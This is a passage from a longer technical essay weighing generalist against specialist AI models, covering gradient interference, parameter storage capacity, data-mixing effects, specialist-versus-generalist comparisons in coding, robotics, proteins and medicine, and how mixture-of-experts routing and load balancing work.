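Their results suggest that two tasks sometimes interfere in a large language model, but much less consistently than we would expect from the nine-task example. They did not measure how much the tasks shared representations, so the results cannot show whether more sharing leads to more interference.

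Language models can also work on several tasks in a single step. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gave models a mixture of examples of adding two numbers, some with the answer in digits and others with it in English, French or Spanish. The models then assigned substantial probabilities to more than one form of the correct answer. A small model trained on only one task at a time could do this too. When half the examples had the second character of a string as the answer and half had the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about one half. Larger models could combine more tasks.

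Under Petri and Musslick's model, these tasks conflict because they share both an input and an output. They do conflict in one sense, since the model performing them can print only one answer at a time. But it has prepared several answers, much as the football player in an earlier example might consider two kicks before making one.

### Sharing knowledge without sharing activity

A brain stores knowledge in the connections between nerve cells and uses it by activating those same cells. Two tasks that need the same knowledge at the same moment therefore have to use the same cells. The networks in the drone experiment had the same problem because they had to do both tasks in a single pass from input to output.

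A computer can apply the same knowledge, stored as one set of parameters, to two inputs and keep the intermediate results apart, so that neither task affects the other. Ravi and colleagues concede in a footnote that running each task on its own copy of the network avoids the limit, but they object that this takes memory and computation in proportion to the number of tasks. That is a reasonable concern for a small battery-powered drone, but it shows only that serial work saves resources, not that shared knowledge forces it on every system.

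The extra work can also add little time. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Stream LLMs* that a language model's speed usually depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation, so producing several sequences of text at once takes hardly longer than producing one. They argue that chatbots read, think and write in turn only because developers trained them on conversations in which each message ends before the next begins.

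To test this, Su and colleagues trained small models to handle several streams of text in parallel, each able to draw on what the others had produced. A model with 4 billion parameters began solving mathematics problems while still reading them. It got 64 per cent right on one test, compared with 61 per cent for the same model trained in the usual way, and the delay fell by 42 per cent. In another experiment, a third stream checked the solution as the model wrote it. This was about as accurate as checking afterwards and cut the delay by 41 per cent.

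So at least some of the serial work in current language models comes from how they are trained. But Su and colleagues expect less benefit for work such as writing proofs, where each step depends on the one before. The streams in their experiments also all served one task, so the results don't show that a model could write a proof in one stream and plan a journey in another without doing either worse.

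Sparse routing, as in mixture-of-experts models, partly separates tasks. If the router sends two tasks to different experts, they share fewer parameters and can interfere in fewer places. But they still share the rest of the network, and the router may send both to the same expert. Separate copies of the network are more reliable, because each copy has all the knowledge and handles only one task. Copying doesn't remove conflicts outside the network, so two copies that control the same robot arm still have to take turns.

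## Whether learning many tasks helps or harms each one

Separate copies of a network can each do a different task, but they all use the same parameters, so training has to find values that suit every task. Tasks can therefore interfere with each other during training, even if the system never performs two of them at once.

Goldfeder and colleagues say negative transfer can occur because tasks have conflicting gradients or because they compete for limited capacity. These two causes are connected, as a small example shows.

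### How practice at one task can undo another

Suppose a network has only two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, which both start at zero. It has to learn tasks A and B, whose losses are

*L*_A = ½(θ₁ − 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)²

*L*_B = ½(θ₁ + 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)².

The best value of θ₁ is 2 for task A and −2 for task B, while the best value of θ₂ is 1 for both. At the start, the gradient is (−2, −1) for A and (2, −1) for B. One step of gradient descent on A alone, with η = 0.1, moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.1). The loss on A falls from 2.5 to 2.025, but the loss on B rises from 2.5 to 2.825.

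For small steps, the effect of A's training on B is roughly

change in *L*_B ≈ −η(∇*L*_A · ∇*L*_B),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. Here that gives (−2 × 2) + (−1 × −1) = −3, which predicts a rise of 0.3. If the best values of θ₁ had been 0.5 and −0.5, the sum would have been 0.75 instead, and practice at A would have improved B.

Training on both tasks equally does not solve the problem. The average gradient is (0, −1), so θ₂ moves to 1 and θ₁ stays at zero. Both losses get stuck at 2, while two separate networks could each reach zero.

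One extra parameter does solve it. Suppose the network receives a signal indicating the task, and uses θ₁ + θ₃ in place of θ₁ for task A and θ₁ − θ₃ for task B. Both losses can then reach zero with θ₃ set to 2. The two tasks' gradients for θ₃ have the same sign from the start, since raising θ₃ lowers both losses. The network now does as well as two specialists with two parameters each, but needs only three parameters in total because both tasks use θ₂.

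So the gradients in this example conflicted only because the network was too small to treat the tasks differently. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for models of any size. A model's excess loss on a task is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Excess loss cannot be negative, so if a generalist's average excess loss over all its tasks is zero, its excess loss on each task is also zero, and no specialist can beat it. But the theorem does not show that a real generalist can reach zero excess loss, which depends partly on how much the model can store.

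### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They picked each fact at random from a fixed list, so they knew how much information it contained. A date of birth had 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and the five facts together came to about 47 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

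At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for the five facts about each of 300 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences of tokens instead. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers gave models larger and larger sets of sequences until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from the same kind of test on another family of models.

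| Bits per parameter | Storage with 1 billion parameters | Storage with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.1 gigabytes | 98 gigabytes |
| 2 | 0.25 gigabytes | 250 gigabytes |
| 3.6 | 0.45 gigabytes | 450 gigabytes |

The last column is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues trained no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Real facts may also be harder to store than invented ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that 7 billion parameters can store an encyclopaedia and a library of textbooks, unless Wikidata contains far more facts or ordinary training stores them much less efficiently.

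Even so, these numbers are large by human standards. Zheng and Meister's estimate of how much a person takes in implies that a model with 15 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter, could store a century's worth. A model with a trillion parameters could store more than 60 times that much.

Models are also trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it cannot memorise most of its text and has to learn patterns that apply in many places. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, the models memorised less and began to learn general patterns. Limited capacity can therefore favour knowledge that many tasks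 share, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the bottleneck argument.

### When a subject gets no room at all

General patterns help less with isolated facts, such as the birthday of an invented person. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven tokens of junk for every token of biography. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much about people as they had without the junk. Even 1,000 appearances did not quite bring them back to that level. Putting a special marker at the start of every biography reduced the loss at 100 appearances from twentyfold to twofold.

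Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model trained on mixed data can learn almost nothing from one part of the mixture. They combined biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter or less of the training text, and it improved steadily only once they made up more than about 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, the model still remembered almost nothing after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. With the share held fixed, models below a certain size knew almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger ones knew more than 60 per cent.

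The small model probably had enough capacity to store the biographies. If they contained about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they totalled 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each. The model seems to have used that capacity for web text instead.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their size. Suppose the *m*th unit of capacity that a model uses for web text lowers its loss on web text by 1/*m*, while each unit it uses for biographies lowers its loss on biographies by 0.01 until it has stored them all. Training weights each loss by its share of the data. If biographies make up 10 per cent of the text, a unit used for them lowers the total loss by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, while the *m*th unit used for web text lowers it by 0.9/*m*. Web text therefore gives the larger reduction until *m* reaches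 900. A model with 800 units learns no biographies, however long it trains, and one with 1,000 units uses 100 of them for biographies. If the share of biographies rises to 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 400 units.

This is good evidence for specialisation among small models. A small generalist may learn nothing about a rare subject that a specialist of the same size could learn easily. Removing a random part of the biographies made models remember more people, because the remaining biographies appeared more often. The case for specialisation is weaker for large models, since increasing a model's size can be enough to take it past the threshold.

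### Sixteen specialists against one generalist

These experiments show that subjects can compete for space, but they don't show how a team of specialists would do against a generalist with the same training budget. At Apple, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 groups by topic and trained one model on all of them for a while. They then made 16 copies and trained each on a different group. For each new question, a simple program picked the copy whose topic was closest.

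The comparison model was the same size as each copy and trained on as many tokens as the original model and its 16 copies combined. The specialists scored 1.5 to 2 per cent higher on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. In another comparison, they also predicted specialised text, such as court opinions and research papers, with about 9 per cent less error on average, by a standard measure.

The specialists and the generalist were trained on the same collection of text with the same amount of compute, and each answer came from a model of the same size. But the specialists together had 16 times as many parameters as the generalist. Their 2 per cent lead is small for that much extra memory, and a generalist with the same memory might have closed the gap.

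The specialists also needed general training. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, the best plan devoted almost half of all training to the common stage. Specialists that skipped this stage did much worse than the generalist. This fits the earlier example of the ten crafts, in which everyone needs some of the same lessons.

Seto and colleagues used invented phone books to test when a network learning two tasks should be split in two. A small network had to memorise two books of 80,000 entries each. If the books were identical, training one network on both throughout worked best. If they shared half their entries or none, it was best to split the network in two after 20 to 40 per cent of the training. Networks trained on both books for much longer before the split retained very little.

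The researchers conclude that two different books contained too much for one network. However, the phone numbers came to about 11.7 million bits, less than one bit for each of the network's 12.9 million parameters, so the network may have lacked training more than capacity.

### Robots that practise many tasks

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, compared a robot-control network trained on many tasks with networks of the same size and design that each learned one task from scratch. The multitask network was trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The people who judged the robots did not know which network was in control.

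The generalist did not beat the specialists at first. On 16 simulated tasks it had trained on, it was significantly better than the specialists on three and significantly worse on four. With real robots in ordinary conditions, it was worse overall.

The team then trained copies of the generalist further, each on a single task. On average across tasks, these copies did better than the specialists trained from scratch, and they could match the specialists' performance with between a third and a fifth of the demonstrations. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, a copy that saw 15 per cent of the demonstrations beat a specialist that saw all of them. The copies were significantly better on three of the 16 simulated tasks in familiar conditions, and on ten when the team changed such things as the lighting, camera positions and colours.

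One of the exceptions was the copy trained to turn a cup upside down. In ordinary conditions, it did much worse than the specialist and failed to move at all in 89 of 200 attempts.

Each specialist had the same demonstrations of its own task as the corresponding copy of the generalist, but the generalist's earlier practice meant that total data and compute were unequal. The study therefore does not show that breadth is better than an equal amount of practice at one task. However, a robot that spent 1,700 hours moving a kiwi fruit to the middle of a table would probably learn very little after the first few hours. The best systems in the study had learned broadly before they specialised, which gives some support to both sides of the debate.

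### A programming specialist and its successor

OpenAI adapted its general model o1 to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI gave the model more training in programming and added a procedure designed for the contest, which generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced the same results, and chose up to 50 to submit. The resulting specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field.

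OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. With the same limit of 50 submissions, it scored about 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It generated only about 1,000 solutions per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. In training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a second program that was slow but reliable and comparing the two programs' outputs.

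Specialising the general model o1 greatly improved its rating on CodeForces, a website for programming contests, but the newer general model did better still. o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra training in programming raised this to 1,807, and the hand-designed procedure raised it to 2,214. The newer general model reached 2,724.

o1-ioi and o3 differed in much more than specialisation. o3 had more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model. The comparison mainly shows that a specialised model can become obsolete quickly when general models are improving fast.

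Hand-designed procedures can still help general models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Like o1-ioi's, their method generated many solutions, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. Some of what made o1-ioi a specialist was therefore the way the model was used, which does not require a model to be weaker in other subjects.

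### Proteins and laboratory science

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example of a successful specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise that its designers chose both its training and its structure for this one task. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes, unless it developed specialised internal parts.

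This is plausible, because protein folding has little in common with most of what people want from an AI, so a system that learned both would have little to share between them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does more than its predecessor, but it adds only closely related tasks, such as predicting how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Goldfeder and colleagues cite no generalist of the same size trained on the same protein data with the same compute, so AlphaFold shows that a specialist can be excellent, but not how much worse it would have been if it had also learned something else.

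General models have done better on some other protein tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model for science with Biology-Instruction, a specialist in biology. On a test of how proteins fluoresce, the generalist scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. On a test of protein function, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. Both had learned from the same biological data, but the generalist was larger, and the developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language for it. A specialist that scores below 3 has hardly learned the task, so beating it is weak evidence that breadth helps. Neither test involves the problem that AlphaFold solves.

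*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) covers more models and tests how well they interpret images of experimental evidence. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent, and 24 general ones averaged 37.3 per cent. The paper warns that the comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size, training or the settings used to run the models. A general model may beat a specialist because its developer spent more on it, even if specialising would have been a better use of the same money.

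### Doctors' questions and phishing emails

In medicine, a specialised tool recently outperformed three general-purpose models in a large evaluation. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that physicians had asked at work. Physicians in the relevant specialties compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's highest score was 38.8, for the quality of its sources.

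The 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company produced the survey and emailed it to physicians. This may have favoured its product but is unlikely to explain the whole result, because OpenEvidence's accuracy score on a separate set of medical questions fell to 14.1 but remained the highest. Answer length was another factor, since all four systems did better on accuracy when their answers were the longer of the pair, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter.

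Feng and colleagues compared finished products without equalising size, data or compute. They attribute the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. For instance, the better sources may come from a better search system, which a general model could also use.

Other evidence favours general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians. It also cites tests in which clinical systems built around a language model were slightly more accurate than the model alone, but in some cases used more than ten times as many tokens. If energy is the scarce resource, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, a fair comparison would give the general model the same number of tokens.

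*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared narrow and broad training in three language models that detect phishing emails. Each model had one version trained on a single collection of emails and another trained on several collections combined. The models were scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed phishing emails and false alarms. With the broader data, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.91 for Gemma and from 0.81 to 0.84 for Mistral, but fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama.

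The two versions of each model were the same size but had different training data. Each version was tested on emails similar to its own training data, so the scores do not show which would do better on the same emails. But all three models had the same two tests, so a difference in difficulty between the tests cannot by itself explain why Gemma improved and Llama got worse. The effect of broader training therefore seems to depend on the model.

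Specialising might also damage a model's other abilities. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a cybersecurity model with a general model of the same size on ten general tests, and presents the results as evidence that the specialist kept its general abilities. If so, the model had enough capacity to specialise in cybersecurity without losing much of its general ability.

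### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Good models tend to be good at most things, whereas if every new skill came at the expense of others, one might expect models that are good at mathematics to be bad at something else. The research group Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of tests rank the same models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

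Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor behind the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every test had a positive weight in it. The analysis estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the tests look more alike than they are.

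A much weaker second component was high for models that did well at computer-based office work but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Versions of Claude had the highest values, and GPT-5 had the lowest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on agents that write code. This suggests that developers' choices still affect what their models are good at.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores. Epoch AI takes the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which a system can be broad but developers must pay extra for each ability.

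The common factor also does not show that an individual model avoids trade-offs. Rich households tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, even though any household that spends more on its house has less left for a car. Similarly, suppose three developers have 10, 20 and 30 units of effort, and each unit adds one point in either mathematics or coding. They divide their effort as follows.

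| Developer's total effort | Mathematics score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 30 | 16 | 14 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.90, even though each developer can gain a point in one subject only by losing a point in the other. Real models differ in much the same way, since newer ones usually have more computing power and better training. Epoch AI itself warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

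A high correlation also does not show how many things a model can do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply how many there are. Scores on two tests could correlate perfectly across models that could do nothing else.

To find trade-offs within a model, researchers must keep its size and training budget fixed and change only the mixture of tasks. Gu and colleagues did this by varying the share of biographies in the training text. Such experiments would be extremely expensive on the largest current models, so most of the direct evidence comes from much smaller ones.

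## How modular and mixture-of-experts models divide their work

A network of fixed size may be able to reduce conflict between tasks by using different parameters for different inputs, as mixture-of-experts (MoE) models do. Goldfeder and colleagues count these models as evidence for their view. They argue that tasks which share parameters can harm each other, and call models that route inputs to separate groups of parameters "a technological acknowledgment of this limitation". If they are right, the engineers who build such models have already conceded that a generalist that uses the same parameters for every input does not work well.

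### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter in a layer helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token.

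Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described the version on which later language models built. Let *x* be the list of numbers for a token. The router multiplies *x* by a table of trainable weights to get a score *h*ᵢ for each expert *i*. It keeps the *k* highest scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to one:

*G*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ),

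where the sum covers only the *k* experts it has kept. Every other expert gets a weight of zero. If *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the output of the whole layer is

*y* = Σᵢ *G*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*).

An expert with a weight of zero adds nothing to this sum, so the computer does not need to run it.

Suppose there are four experts, *k* is 2, and each expert's output is a single number instead of a long list. The router gives the experts scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, so it keeps the first and the third. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

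| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.27 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | not computed | 0 |

The layer's output is about 6.8. The next token will have different scores and may go to experts 2 and 4.

Gradient descent trains the router along with the rest of the network, without labels showing which expert suits which token. If more weight on expert 1 and less on expert 3 would have improved the prediction, the update shifts the weights that way. When *k* is 1, rescaling would always set the single expert's weight to one, whatever its score. The router would then have no gradient to learn from, so designs that use one expert skip the rescaling.

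The update leaves experts 2 and 4 unchanged, because they had no effect on the output. Routing could prevent interference in this way. If all tokens from task A go to one expert and all tokens from task B go to another, training on A can neither damage nor improve the expert that B uses, so routing can block helpful transfer as well as negative transfer.

An MoE model therefore has many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of six models that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the other 32 billion are kept in memory in case the next token needs them.

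### Keeping every expert busy

Without some correction, the router tends to send everything to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert with a small early lead processes more tokens and improves with the extra training, so the router scores it even higher. The neglected experts don't improve because they get no training.

The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty to the loss. They defined an expert's importance as the sum of its weights over all the tokens in a batch. The penalty is

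*w* × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²,

where *w* is a number that they tuned by hand. If a batch has eight tokens and the four experts have importances of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 and the variance is 6, so the penalty is 1.5*w*. If each expert has an importance of 2, the penalty is zero.

A second penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives, because two experts can have the same importance when one processes a few tokens with large weights and the other many with small weights. The experts sit on different machines, and a machine that receives far more tokens than the others can run short of memory or delay them. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores, which helps spread the work because an expert that would have narrowly missed selection is sometimes chosen.

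Load balancing can work against specialisation by subject. Suppose a batch is 70 per cent ordinary prose, 10 per cent computer code, 10 per cent mathematics and 10 per cent French. If four experts take one subject each, the penalty is 1.08*w*. To bring it to zero, the router has to give each expert a quarter of the tokens. The prose expert must then hand over almost two thirds of its prose, which makes up 60 per cent of the work of each of the other three.

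More experts can resolve the conflict between balancing and specialisation by subject. With ten, seven could handle prose and one could handle each of the other subjects, and all ten would process the same amount of text. However, a batch containing only code would bring the conflict back, because the model would have to split the code equally among all ten experts to avoid a penalty. How much balancing suppresses specialisation by subject therefore depends on the number of experts and on how engineers mix the batches.

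### From dividing problems to saving computation

The first MoE researchers wanted their experts to divide up a problem. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published in 1991 by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, presented a way to train several networks so that each learned to handle some of the examples. In a test on telling vowels apart, the method split the task into parts that very simple networks could solve. Interference was a concern at the time, because a single network trained on different subtasks on different occasions tended to learn slowly and generalise badly. Goldfeder and colleagues' interpretation fits this early work well.

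By 2017 the aim had changed to adding parameters without adding much computation. A network's number of parameters limits how much information it can absorb, but in a dense network, more parameters also mean more computation for every word. Shazeer and colleagues therefore placed a mixture of experts inside a larger network as one of its layers.

To isolate the effect of adding experts, the main experiment varied their number from 4 to 4,096 while keeping computation at about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. Each expert had about a million parameters, and four were active at a time. The model with four experts did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The one with 4,096 had 24 per cent lower perplexity, which measures how many words a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next one. In another comparison, a model with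 4.3 billion parameters narrowly beat the best published result, from a network with 151 million, after the same number of passes through the data. The larger model used 6 per cent as much computation per word.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified routing by sending each token to a single expert. They trained models up to seven times faster with the same computing resources and reached a trillion parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this paper to support their claim about routing, but the benefits it reports are speed and size.

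Specialisation returned as an aim in 2024 with DeepSeekMoE, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of its two distinctive features is fine-grained experts, which are smaller and more numerous than usual. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, which allows 120 pairs. If the engineers cut each expert into four and use eight of the resulting 64, the computation stays the same, but the router can choose from more than 4 billion combinations. In principle, this lets it match experts to tokens much more precisely.

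The other feature is shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. If every subject needs grammar, for example, a shared expert can learn it once so that each ordinary expert doesn't have to learn it separately. So even a design that aims for specialised experts reserves part of the model for general knowledge.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) reports that the DeepSeek team got better results with finer-grained experts. DeepSeek's model, with 16 billion parameters of which 2.5 billion were active, matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data.

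### MoE and dense models with equal resources

In DeepSeek's comparison, the MoE model has more than twice as many total parameters as the dense model. Other comparisons equalise training computation, but the MoE model may then have nearly 100 times as many parameters as the dense one and need more data. Li and colleagues asked whether an MoE model could still perform better than a dense one with the same total parameters, training computation and data.

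It is hard to make all three equal. The computation used in training is roughly

3 × (computation per token) × (number of tokens).

An MoE model with a fifth of its parameters active does about a fifth as much computation on each token as a dense model of the same size, so it has to process about five times as many tokens to use the same total computation. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, it needed 4.6 times as many. They therefore compared the models twice, first training the MoE model on more text than the dense model, then training it on the dense model's text several times over.

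Researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They varied the proportion of active parameters from 9 to 58 per cent, and about 20 per cent worked best at both sizes. Among the smaller models, the best mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, trained on extra text, predicted new text better than a dense model trained with the same computation, by 0.0064 bits per character. A dense model trained with almost twice the computation beat the MoE model by 0.0049 bits per character. At equal computation, MoE models outperformed dense models when about 15 to 48 per cent of their parameters were active.

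When the MoE models had to reread the same text, they did slightly worse than with fresh text but still predicted better than dense models. So the answer to the researchers' question is yes for predicting text, but people also want models to do other things. Li and colleagues also gave 16 tests to three models with about 7 billion parameters: a dense model, an MoE model trained on fresh text and an MoE model trained on repeated text. The dense model had used 1.9 times as much computation as either MoE model. The MoE model trained on fresh text beat it on 12 of the tests, but the one trained on repeated text beat it on only four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the dense model scored 31.3 per cent, the MoE model with fresh text 32.9, and the one with repeated text 24.6. The last score is no better than guessing, since each question has four options.

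The dense model used more computation, so the results don't contradict the claim about equal resources. But they suggest that training repeatedly on the same text is a poor way to learn facts. It seems to do less harm to reasoning, and after further training on examples of good answers, the best MoE models trained on repeated text did better than the others.

Another team found that larger models should have a smaller proportion of their parameters active. Li and colleagues acknowledge this finding but suspect that the team's models had too little training. However, the models that Li and colleagues trained had no more than 7 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B activates less than 9 per cent of its parameters. Its developers did not have to keep the total fixed, and a company with plenty of memory may be willing to add experts that the model seldom uses.

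### What routing concedes

Li and colleagues' models also offer some evidence about whether MoE models do well because they keep tasks apart. Among their 2-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text, those with more active parameters predicted better, though the gains were largest when the active proportion was low. If shared parameters mainly did harm, we would expect the opposite. The advantage of MoE models at equal computation seems to come largely from training on more text, which is possible because each token requires less computation. This evidence is only suggestive, since activating more parameters also increases the computation per token, which could hide some interference.

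The best design in these experiments also did much of its work in parts that every token used. Its first layer was dense. In the other layers, the shared expert was as large as all the experts chosen by the router combined, so it did half of the experts' work on each token. MoE models thus combine modular specialisation with "uniform shared parameters for all inputs", which Goldfeder and colleagues contrast.

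Shazeer and colleagues reported their gains on sentences from news articles, where the model had only one task, predicting the next word. If experts served to stop different tasks from harming each other, a model with one task should hardly need thousands of them. A defender of Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, with some justification, that news covers football, elections and share prices, and that predicting words about each is a different task.

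Routing is useful because using every parameter for every token is wasteful. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' premise that energy is finite, but not their conclusion that a system must restrict its range. An MoE model uses a small part of its knowledge at any moment and can use a different part a moment later, like Simon's animal, which has many goals but pursues one at a time. Adding experts can even increase how much the model knows with almost no extra computation, as the increase from 4 experts to 4,096 showed.

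Goldfeder and colleagues also say that such models "achieve their best performance through internal specialization". Whether this is true depends on what the experts learn. Li and colleagues conjecture that activating 20 per cent of the parameters works well because it encourages experts to specialise. They did not test this, and they write that nobody had yet clearly observed such specialisation, even in the best MoE models. Zhou and colleagues have since found groups of units that respond to particular subjects, but these groups are spread across experts that handle several subjects.

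### When a divided network divides its work

An MoE model is one kind of modular network. A module is a part of a network with many connections inside it and few to the rest. Building a network out of modules doesn't guarantee that each one will do its own kind of work. Researchers have studied whether this happens in small networks where they know what a sensible division would look like.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, invented problems with a known number of rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a label *c* that names a rule. The correct answer is

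*y* = α_c *x*₁ + β_c *x*₂,

so each rule multiplies the two numbers by its own constants and adds the results. The modular networks had exactly as many modules as there were rules, from 2 up to 32. The ideal division of labour was therefore one module for each rule.

The researchers compared four systems. The first was a single undivided network. In the second, the modules learned when to contribute to the answer. The third was similar, but which modules contributed depended only on the rule's label, not on the two numbers. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand. They trained about 20,000 networks in total, including versions for more complicated rules.

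The system with hand-assigned modules usually performed best, by a substantial margin when there were many rules. The system that had to learn how to divide the work among its modules beat the undivided network only slightly. With just a few rules, the undivided network did about as well and sometimes better. A useful division of labour therefore existed, but ordinary training did not find it.

One common failure was collapse, in which some modules did nothing while others covered several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured this by

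1 − *R* × min *p*(*m*),

where *R* is the number of modules and *p*(*m*) is module *m*'s share of the activity. With four equally busy modules, this is 1 − 4 × 0.25, or zero. If one module never runs, it is 1.

To measure specialisation, they asked how much the active module reveals about the rule:

1 − *I*(module; rule) / log *R*.

*I* is the information that the active module and the rule give about each other, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The measure is 0 if each rule has its own module and 1 if the active module gives no information about the rule. Suppose four rules are equally common. Two have a module each, the other two share a third module, and the fourth module is idle. The active module then gives 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the measure is 0.25.

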